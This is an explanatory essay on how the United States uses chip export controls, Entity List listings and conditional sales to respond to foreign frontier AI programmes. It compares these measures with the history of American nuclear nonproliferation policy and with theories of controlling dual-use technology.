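# How the United States responds to foreign frontier AI programmes

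## What counts as a foreign frontier AI programme and what Washington can do about it

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems with capabilities at or near the best achieved at a given date. Developers train and run these systems on large numbers of specialised chips, most of which American companies design. A foreign frontier AI programme is an effort by a company or state outside the United States to build such systems or the computing capacity for them. This includes laboratories that trail the leaders but are trying to catch up, and governments that train no models of their own but pay for data centres to house the chips.

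Since October 2022 the United States has used its control over chips to slow some of these programmes, sold to others on conditions, and left others alone. Most of the measures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Its recent texts use "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the term.

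### The programmes Washington meets

China's leading AI developers are companies that run their own laboratories, though the state supports and regulates them. DeepSeek, for example, is a Hangzhou firm that grew out of a hedge fund. It trains large language models and publishes their trained parameters, so anyone can copy and run them. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

In partner states, which cooperate with Washington on security or technology without a mutual defence commitment, the programme is often a state-funded building project. The clearest case is the United Arab Emirates, where G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi technology group, is building a very large data-centre campus to hold American chips and serve American and other tenants. The main thing the Emirates need from Washington is permission to buy the chips.

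Allied countries, which have a mutual defence commitment from the United States, have national developers. Mistral AI in Paris, for example, trains its own models, largely on American chips, and French politicians promote it as an alternative to American suppliers.

These categories overlap in practice, since a Chinese company can train its model in a Malaysian data centre full of American hardware. Much of the US rule-writing in 2026 deals with that arrangement.

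### The inputs, and how far American law reaches

A programme needs chips, the equipment to make them, or rented time on someone else's chips. It also needs capital, skilled people and, very often, access to existing models to build on or learn from.

The United States can control these inputs mainly through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere and some goods that foreigners make abroad. BIS can attach a licence requirement to an item, a recipient or a use. It restricts recipients through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may send specified goods only with a licence. BIS first published the list in 1997 to name organisations involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction, and later widened it to cover other threats to national security and foreign policy. Americans may still buy from a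 listed organisation, and BIS may grant a licence to sell to it.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. If a Taiwanese factory uses American technology or equipment to make a chip for a Chinese customer, the rule can apply even if the chip never enters the United States. BIS expanded these controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which created two new foreign direct product rules, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

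| Input | How Washington can reach it | Where the reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Export licences; the foreign direct product rule | Smuggled chips; chips China makes for itself |
| Chipmaking equipment | The same rules | Dutch and Japanese suppliers also answer to their own governments |
| Rented computing | A licence requirement for data centres with large Chinese customers, since 19 November 2026 | Smaller volumes; doubts about BIS's legal authority |
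| Capital | Treasury limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip firms | Chinese and Gulf money |
| Skilled people | Visas; limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories | Engineers who train and work at home |
| Existing models | Pressure on American developers to refuse customers | Open-weight models, which nobody can recall |

The reach of US export controls over rented computing has been unclear. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not state whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them in nearby countries.

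BIS closed most of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than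 twice that amount without a licence. The new rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

BIS's authority to do all this is open to challenge. It used to advise that supplying computing power fell outside the regulations, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that BIS itself had lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act to give it that authority, and that Congress has not passed it.

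The United States has less control over existing models than it did before. The November rule also rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the export control on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model.

### Who holds the pen

Commerce, through BIS, issues the rules and the listings. Treasury runs financial sanctions and the limits on investment abroad, State deals with the foreign governments concerned, and Defense judges military use. The National Security Council, the president's coordinating staff, is responsible for bringing the departments to one position, and the president can overrule any of them. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS acts, and can summon officials to explain their decisions.

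A dispute in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how this works. Megaspeed was accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted the company on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), citing six unnamed sources, reports that President Trump approved action against suspected diverters in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up each time, warning at the last meeting of a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the rest.

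BIS announced the remote-access rule ten days after the president's third approval. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, something an agency seldom says publicly about its own rule. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and the company now needs US approval to buy AI chips, the Hindustan Times reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm linked to alleged Chinese spy*. Congress acted late, through oversight. Two senior Democrats demanded that Lutnick preserve his records on Nvidia exports, Republican committee chairmen asked for testimony, and Lutnick reportedly agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to the Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent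 criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

### Coercion, inducement and acquiescence

Coercion means harming a programme or threatening to, including by denying it the inputs it needs. The visible signs are a new licence requirement, an Entity List entry, a refused application or a public threat. Inducement means offering something of value, such as chips, investment or market access, in return for conduct that Washington wants. It shows up as a licence with terms attached or an investment agreement with security promises. The same legal instrument can serve either purpose. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates, but Holland & Knight's lawyers describe an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities, and Washington can offer that approval in exchange for good conduct.

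Acquiescence means knowing of a programme and taking no significant step to stop or shape it. It is the hardest of the three to identify, because an observer has to show that officials knew and inaction has several causes. For example, Washington appeared to be tolerating Megaspeed in the summer of 2026, but if later reporting is right, the president had already decided to act and his order had stalled.

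A conditional threat is a form of coercion that the target can avoid by meeting a demand. Denial, another form, withholds an input and need not include terms for getting it back. The November rule uses both. For Chinese companies, the licence requirement depends on where the parent is headquartered, so they cannot escape it by changing their conduct. In the same rule, BIS threatens the governments of third countries with penalties if they "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. Those governments can avoid the penalties by policing their data centres.

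The stated purposes of the controls on China also point to denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them, and Squire Patton Boggs summarised the aim of the December 2024 rules as "delaying China's development of advanced AI". If the aim is delay, no concession by China could satisfy it. The success of denial is also harder to judge than that of a threat, because outsiders can often see whether a target has changed its behaviour, but nobody can directly observe whether a programme is slower than it would otherwise have been.

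The United States can still use denial as a bargaining chip later. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. After talks with Beijing, it suspended the extension that November, and a year later it prolonged the suspension to January 2027. BIS also reviews licence applications under the remote-access rule case by case, so it can make exceptions.

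Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, describes a starker version of the choice, which he calls the "rival AI deployment problem". One actor has convincing evidence of a more than 75 per cent chance that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears the result. It can acquiesce, which avoids conflict but lets the rival alone decide how safe the system is and whom it serves. It can seek an agreement before deployment on safety tests and limits on use, if each side can find a way to verify that the other is complying. Or it can threaten coercion, ranging from sanctions to sabotage to military strikes. Belfield expects coercion to carry some risk of war and to delay a determined state more often than stop it. He thinks agreement is the least bad option. His list of sanctions includes ordering American cloud companies to refuse particular customers, which is close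 to what BIS did in November 2026.

This scheme has no separate category for inducement. The closest is agreement, since both are bargains, but Belfield's agreement would limit what each rival does with its AI, while an inducement offers one side a benefit in return for its conduct and places no limits on the United States. Inducement also suits a different kind of state. Belfield assumes a hostile state that runs its own project and a single decisive moment of deployment, though he says gradual progress seems more plausible. The Emirates are a customer that wants American chips, so they will accept conditions that a rival would refuse.

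### Three explanations for the choice

One explanation is that officials respond to the harm they think a programme could do. If so, measures should tighten as capability or hostility grows, and be harshest where both are high. BIS defends the November rule on these grounds, citing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

If economic value drives US policy, we would expect sales and exemptions wherever American firms or the US government stand to gain. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips in exchange for a 25 per cent tariff seems to fit this pattern. The decision is also hard to reconcile with The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), in which Bessent says Trump's limit was the H100, the H200's predecessor. But the sale does not prove that economic value drove the decision,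 because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued for such sales on security grounds. He maintains that China has less reason to develop its own chips if it can buy older American ones.

If alliance status governs the choice, treaty allies should get chips freely whatever they build, partners should get them on conditions, and rivals should get none. Chinese companies are treated as this predicts, but they would be treated the same way if perceived risk governed the choice, so their case does not show which factor matters. Southeast Asia and Brazil are more informative. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely to reach prohibited users. The rule applies to Thailand and Brazil even though both have mutual defence treaties with the United States, Thailand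 through the Manila Pact and Brazil through the Rio Treaty.

Recipients with an American parent company are exempt from that five-country requirement. This fits an economic motive, though one could also argue that American firms are less likely to divert chips. WilmerHale's lawyers note that the separate control on data centres with Chinese customers has no such exemption. American cloud companies lose business under that control, so it is hard to explain by commercial interest.

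France is the least helpful case for telling the three explanations apart. Washington leaves Mistral alone, and all three predict this because France is an ally, Mistral buys American chips, and its models have trailed the best American ones. The explanations would predict different responses if an allied laboratory overtook the American leaders, but no allied laboratory had done so as of December 2026.

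## How Washington treated foreign nuclear programmes

Since 1945, the United States has tried to stop or slow the nuclear weapons programmes of other countries, including close allies as well as enemies. Declassified papers now show much of what US officials knew and why they acted. Once a state had openly exploded a nuclear device, nobody could seriously dispute that it had one, an advantage officials do not have with frontier AI.

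### From selective to universal opposition

The United States was at first permissive toward its allies' nuclear programmes. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) traces how it came to oppose any new nuclear state, ally or not. Four scholars reviewed the book in a roundtable for H-Diplo, an online network of diplomatic historians, and Miller responded (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

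President Dwight Eisenhower thought nuclear weapons would inevitably spread. In 1957, US intelligence estimated that a French or Swedish bomb would not necessarily lead other Western European states to build their own. John F. Kennedy at first opposed France's arsenal, but later offered to supply missiles for it if France joined the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear force.

In Miller's account, China's first nuclear test in October 1964 changed this by making officials expect a nuclear domino effect, in which one state's bomb makes other states more likely to seek one. In 1963 the intelligence agencies had judged that India probably would not start a weapons programme in response to a Chinese test, but shortly after the test they put the chance at better than even. If one state's bomb so readily leads others to seek their own, Washington cannot let a few friends have the bomb and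 still stop everyone else, so it has to oppose them all. The test also drew more attention to proliferation inside government and gave officials who already wanted a tougher policy a chance to push for it. A committee that President Lyndon Johnson set up under Roswell Gilpatric concluded that the United States could still halt the spread of nuclear weapons, but only with Soviet help.

Washington then gave up the Multilateral Force, which had been the main obstacle to a deal with Moscow, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The treaty recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

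Richard Nixon took little interest in foreign nuclear programmes until May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive technology, and Congress began to pass sanctions laws.

Two of the reviewers doubt that fear of dominoes explains so much. Matthew Fuhrmann cites a memorandum of May 1957 in which the CIA already considered it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow France, so the fear is older than the policy. Andrew Coe points out that Washington stopped most would-be nuclear states even after six other countries had the bomb, so one country's success cannot have set off others very easily. He thinks the superpowers colluded to limit the spread of the bomb because, if Washington had let its allies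 go nuclear, Moscow would have let its own do the same, and both would have lost influence over them. Coe also suggests that the Chinese and Indian tests simply exposed gaps in existing policy, China's by showing that a country with modest industry could build a bomb, and India's by showing that civilian exports could feed a weapons programme.

Miller replies that officials worried more after 1964 than before that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own, though he accepts that Fuhrmann is right to ask how much more. Against Coe, he argues that China's test, not France's earlier one, led to the treaty. If Coe is right, a rule against all newcomers depends on a rival great power that also gains from it.

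### Sanctions and the programmes that never began

The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in uranium-enrichment technology without accepting international inspection of all their nuclear sites. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 imposed similar penalties on countries that traded in reprocessing technology, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and on countries outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that exploded a nuclear device. Presidents could waive some of these penalties, but they now had to do so openly.

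In Miller's data, American sanctions succeeded against the nuclear programmes they targeted in only three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea from 2002.

Miller thinks this count misses most of the effect, for a reason he first set out in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). A leader considering a weapons programme will ask whether Washington would punish it and how much that would hurt. A country that trades heavily with the United States, receives its aid or hosts its troops has a lot to lose. If its leader believes the threat, the country never starts a programme, so Washington has nothing to sanction and the success is not among the 22 cases. The countries that go ahead either have little to lose or want the bomb enough to accept the punishment. They have already taken sanctions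 into account by the time Washington imposes them. Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines, which cannot be judged by the number of tickets because the drivers they deter never get one.

Imposed sanctions should therefore work mainly when they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, and both backed down. Iraq and Iran expected American penalties but faced much broader international ones, and they also backed down, though Iran did so only for a time.

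Miller's statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 also supports the argument. He finds that, after 1976, countries more dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue the bomb, even when he accounts for treaty membership. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. South Korea and Taiwan already depended on American protection when they started their programmes, so feeling protected was not enough on its own to keep dependent countries from seeking a bomb.

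Showing that the sanctions laws caused the change is harder. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at about the same time as the laws, and Fuhrmann notes that the treaty had taken effect only a few years earlier. Miller answers that the treaty alone did not stop Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa from starting programmes between 1970 and 1976. He adds that export controls cannot explain why only countries firmly aligned with Washington no longer started programmes, since most suppliers applied the same controls to other countries too. He doubts that such controls achieve much without sanctions behind them. Macdonald also finds too little evidence of what the target governments themselves believed. Miller accepts this, and the gap is a real weakness because his argument depends on what leaders expected.

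The historian Jayita Sarkar questions whether the policy was ever universal. In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. After Congress tightened the rules in 1978, Jimmy Carter waived them to keep reactor fuel flowing to India. His administration said nothing publicly about a suspected South African test in 1979. During the Iran-Iraq war Washington ignored the risk from Iraq's Osirak reactor. Sarkar adds that European firms kept selling sensitive technology in the 1970s, and that a weakened American economy left Washington less able to punish the governments that let them.

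Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven but argues that policy still changed. Before 1964 Washington rarely threatened anyone over a nuclear programme and considered helping France to build its bomb. Afterwards it threatened allies as well and did not help any new nuclear state with its arsenal. He also finds no clear case of a European government transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology after 1980. Miller supports his claim of a general change better than he explains the exceptions. In several of them, Washington wanted something else from the country concerned, which suggests that the country's strategic value often decided whether officials enforced the policy.

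Coe read Miller's book as saying that inducements work less well than sanctions. He objected that a reward for stopping should work as well as a penalty for continuing, if the reward is large and the target must stop to get it. He thought American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to get the benefits anyway. Miller denies claiming that inducements work less well in general, and says a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have persuaded Pakistan to stop. Miller (2019) later urged Washington to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful when a country agrees to a bargain.

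### Allies under pressure

Washington usually mixed these tools. *Defending frenemies*, a comparative history of American policy from Kennedy to George H.W. Bush, describes both inducements and coercive diplomacy toward Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. The table also covers China and India.

| Programme | Risk as Washington saw it | Strategic or economic value | Alliance status | Main response |
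|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, to 1964 | A hostile state with the bomb; neighbours might follow | Almost none | Adversary | Considered an attack, then let the test happen |
| Israel, 1960s | Egypt might ask Moscow for nuclear help | Growing Cold War partner in the Middle East | Partner state | Pressure and visits to its reactor, then a tacit bargain in 1969 |
| South Korea, 1970s | Moscow or Beijing might arm North Korea | Base for American troops | Ally | Threats to the relationship; Seoul dropped its reprocessing plant |
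| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | A violent reaction from Beijing | Falling as Washington turned to Beijing | Ally until 1980 | Repeated pressure; forced closure of a key reactor in 1988 |
| Pakistan, 1980s | An arms race with India | Route for aid to Afghan fighters | Partner state | Waivers and military aid |
| India, from 1998 | Open tests, which Pakistan answered | Large market; later a counterweight to China | Non-aligned, later a partner state | Automatic sanctions, then civil nuclear cooperation |

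The United States pressed hard on South Korea and Taiwan, to which it had treaty commitments. In the mid-1970s South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials told Seoul that the purchase would endanger the wider relationship, including support for South Korea's civilian reactors, and Seoul abandoned the purchase in early 1976. Taiwan promised later that year to stop reprocessing work, but part of the programme continued. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence, Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the programme with plutonium.

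Washington could threaten to withdraw troops, arms and reactor fuel only because it was supplying them through its alliances. Gene Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, makes the same case using West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969. He argues that an ally in a dangerous place can never be fully sure of its protector and will stay interested in a bomb of its own, whereas many scholars hold that a powerful protector stops an ally from going nuclear by making it feel safe. As Miller (2016) explains in a review of the article, Gerzhoy's argument means that the protector must both threaten to abandon the ally if it continues and assure it of protection if it stops.

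The threat and the assurance can undermine each other. Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea for reasons of his own, but later dropped the plan. Had he gone through with it, Seoul would have had less to lose by defying Washington and more reason to want a bomb. Macdonald similarly suggests that Taiwan may have believed American threats but carried on because it expected to be abandoned anyway, or because it thought it could hide the work.

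After 1964 Washington opposed its allies' nuclear programmes too, and the allies that depended on it most were the easiest to stop. These cases are evidence against a simple version of the alliance explanation, in which the United States lets its allies pursue their programmes freely.

### Programmes that Washington tolerated

China before 1964 was the most hostile of the six, and Washington failed to stop its nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to limit China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials also studied air strikes and sabotage. A State Department analysis argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much and that an attack would only delay the programme. On 15 September 1964 Johnson's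 senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack and preferred to let the test go ahead, though they remained open to acting jointly with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb a month later. Washington considered the programme very dangerous, but it also expected action against it to be very risky, and it had no aid or trade with China that it could threaten to cut.

Pakistan was far more vulnerable to US pressure. Carter cut off most aid in April 1979 over its enrichment programme. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the administration still objected to the programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted in a review by the historian Hal Brands in *Article Review Forum 68*, Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). In 1981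 Ronald Reagan obtained a waiver from Congress and a six-year aid package worth about $3.2 billion.

Historians disagree about how much of the policy remained after that. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that the United States did try to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from acquiring the bomb, and then tried to prevent further steps such as testing. Thomas Cavanna, using newly declassified archives, concludes that presidents of both parties put nonproliferation in India and Pakistan aside whenever it conflicted with other strategic goals. The record of 1979 to 1981 fits Cavanna's account better. Washington asked less of Pakistan over that period, even though Pakistan's programme was no less dangerous and the aid had given the United States more leverage.

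In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Francis Gavin (2015) argues that since 1945 the United States has worked to "inhibit" the spread of nuclear weapons, meaning to slow, halt or reverse it and, where that fails, to limit the consequences. The tools range from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive attack. In *War on the Rocks*, he adds export controls and conventional arms sales, and stresses that successive administrations linked tools that people rarely think of together. According to Gavin, Washington often used them on allies and non-allies alike because it wanted to be safe from nuclear attack and free to act abroad. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks this puts too much weight on continuity. He writes that Washington put the needs of the Cold War ahead of nonproliferation when the two clashed.

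Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, explains why a great power would oppose even a friendly country's nuclear weapons. A state that can send its forces into a region loses some of that freedom when a country there acquires nuclear weapons, so it tries to prevent this. The United States can send forces almost anywhere, so it has reason to oppose almost any new nuclear power. A weaker state may welcome proliferation because it constrains stronger ones. In the 1960s China openly supported widespread proliferation to limit American power. In a collection by Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024, *Roundtable Review 15-35*), S.M. Amadae objects to Kroenig's theory that China later stayed neutral over North Korea's weapons, although its forces can reach North Korea. This counterexample is disputable, because Macdonald, writing a few years earlier, saw growing Chinese opposition to those weapons.

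Kroenig's theory explains Washington's general opposition to new nuclear states, but not why Washington gave Pakistan aid in the same decade that it made Taiwan shut down a reactor. Explaining that difference requires looking at what else Washington wanted from each country.

### The test as a legal trigger

Congress increased the penalties for nuclear tests in 1994 with the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act. If a country other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states exploded a nuclear device, the president had to end most aid and all arms sales, stop government credit, oppose loans from international lenders, bar American banks from lending to its government and restrict exports of some controlled goods. He could delay the penalties briefly but could not waive them on his own authority. The act also covered conduct that is easier to hide than a detonation, such as passing a nuclear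 device to another country.

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Bill Clinton imposed sanctions on 13 May. He imposed the same sanctions on Pakistan after it tested on 28 May. Later that year the Commerce Department put many Indian and Pakistani organisations on the Entity List. Congress began to weaken the sanctions almost at once, partly because they hurt Americans. In July it exempted the credits that helped Pakistan to buy American wheat, and in October it gave the president power to waive most of the remaining sanctions for a year. George W. Bush lifted the rest in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

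India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Marvin Miller and Scheinman wrote in *Israel, India, and Pakistan* that the three were very unlikely to join as states without nuclear weapons, and argued for involving them more in the non-proliferation system while they remained outside the treaty. Bush went far in that direction with India. In 2005 he offered it civil nuclear cooperation, and India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection, while keeping its weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in September 2008, and Congress approved the agreement the next month. Washington valued India much more than it had after the tests ten years earlier, because officials hoped for reactor sales and for a partner against a rising China.

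An automatic penalty for testing gave a government that wanted both American aid and a bomb a good reason not to test. It also gave American officials a reason to ask it not to, since a test would force Washington to punish a partner. Such bargains predated the sanctions laws. In *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, Or Rabinowitz describes informal deals in which Washington tolerated the programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan as long as they did not test.

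The first of these deals was with Israel. In 1967 the physicist Edward Teller told a senior CIA official that Israel probably had the bomb. The agency told President Johnson but not his secretaries of state and defence, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2006). American inspectors were still visiting the Israeli reactor at Dimona, and Washington was pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met privately in September 1969. No official record of their agreement is public, but historians have reconstructed it from what followed. Israel would not test a weapon or declare that it had one, and the United States would end the visits and stop demanding that Israel sign the treaty.

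Miller's theory helps to explain why Washington could tolerate secret arsenals. They leave neighbours unsure what a state has and what it intends, and put less political pressure on them to respond. Brands credits American pressure with keeping South Africa's capability hidden until it gave up its weapons, and thinks this pressure may also have helped to keep nuclear weapons hidden in the Middle East. Macdonald is more reserved, writing that the evidence shows Washington went further than many people had thought but does not overturn the view that Washington was softer on valuable partners.

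Officials behaved differently under another law, which required them to make a judgement instead of responding to an event. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certificate every year through 1989, while intelligence about Pakistan's progress mounted. In October 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush declined to sign. Pakistan did not test a device until 1998, so the White House could decide what "possess" meant at a given moment. The law gave Clinton almost no such discretion over India.

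### Persuading countries to join the treaty

Much of Washington's work concerned countries that were not close to building a bomb. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist and former Air Force policy analyst, studied how the United States brought them into the treaty and related agreements. Her book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the subject of the roundtable by Craig and colleagues, ranks countries by how firmly they belong to the American-led order. Those that share many of Washington's interests and values usually join after ordinary diplomacy. Less attached countries need more, such as a material benefit or a personal appeal from the president. Hostile states face coercion, which often fails. Gibbons tests this argument on Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba, and concludes that coercion is rare.

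Miller, who reviewed the book, thinks she defines coercion too narrowly. The United States and Canada hinted to Japan that it might lose its supply of nuclear technology if it did not ratify the treaty. Washington also pressured Indonesia and threatened Egypt and South Africa. Even a personal appeal from an American president can carry an implied threat that relations will suffer if it is refused. If implied threats count, coercion was common. American policy is hard to sort into coercion and inducement for the same reason, since a supplier that offers goods on conditions also implies that it may withhold them.

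Either method works only while the other country needs something that it cannot easily get elsewhere. *The End of Inhibition?* (Kelso Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that this condition is becoming harder to meet. In the 1960s, when Washington persuaded West Germany not to build nuclear weapons, the American share of world power on one common index was about 50 per cent higher than in recent years. The civilian nuclear market has changed even more. Of 33 foreign-built reactors on which work began after 2000, American companies supplied four, while Chinese and Russian companies supplied nineteen. A country that gives up a weapons programme also needs to believe that the next American president will honour the bargain, and domestic politics makes that harder to believe.

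In talks with Vietnam over a 2014 nuclear cooperation agreement, the United States wanted a binding promise that Vietnam would not enrich uranium. Japan and Russia were both willing to sell Vietnam reactors on easier terms, and Washington settled for a statement of intent.

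## Why civilian uses make the line hard to draw

Nuclear technology also has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb, yet most governments agreed to international inspections of their plants. Dual use therefore doesn't by itself prevent states from controlling a technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that how hard a dual-use technology is to control depends on how easily its military and civilian uses can be told apart, and on how widely it is used in the armed forces and the economy.

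### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easy it is to tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, are developed and deployed differently, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

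"Integration" means the range and depth of a technology's uses, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. Nuclear technology has enormous effects but few uses, mainly bombs and electricity, so its integration is low.

If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, each side in an arms control agreement needs more intelligence or closer inspection to catch the other cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one weapon may also learn about many others, and about commercial secrets.

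| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections, as with warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects; states accept close inspection of a narrow activity, as with nuclear fuel | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail, as with cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

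Nuclear inspectors could visit a reactor without learning much about a country's conventional forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. By contrast, the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections close enough to help would reveal too much.

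Vaynman and Volpe tested the argument on 24 military technologies. The evidence is clearest in the dead zone, where states reached almost no agreements. It is more mixed for technologies whose uses are few but hard to tell apart. Three of those six cases produced no agreement, though Vaynman and Volpe attribute two of the failures to other causes.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from outside, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. Governments will refuse that access because many of their other weapons and industries will use the same technology. Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" and suggest that states try to agree on behaviour instead of capabilities. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. Their conclusion about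 AI is a forecast based on other technologies, not on any attempt to negotiate AI limits.

The theory concerns agreements between states, whereas an export control needs no agreement from its target. But the same properties cause problems for the country imposing the control. If officials cannot tell military customers from civilian ones, they cannot safely allow sales only to civilians. If the technology has many uses, each refusal also blocks a legitimate sale. The United States faced both problems when it tried to control exports of computers and encryption.

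### High-performance computers

In the early 1990s there were few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. Governments wanted them for designing weapons and breaking codes, while civilian users wanted them for tasks such as weather forecasting. The Commerce Department controlled their export by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limits above which an exporter needed a licence. From 1996, the table shows the limits for "Tier 3", a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

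| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limits. By 2004 a new desktop machine ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that required a licence in 1992. Buyers could also link several permitted machines into a cluster to get some of the power of a forbidden one. From 1999 the Clinton administration reviewed the limits every six months, and Commerce explained in *High Performance Computers* (2001) that the reviews were meant to keep mass-market products free of controls.

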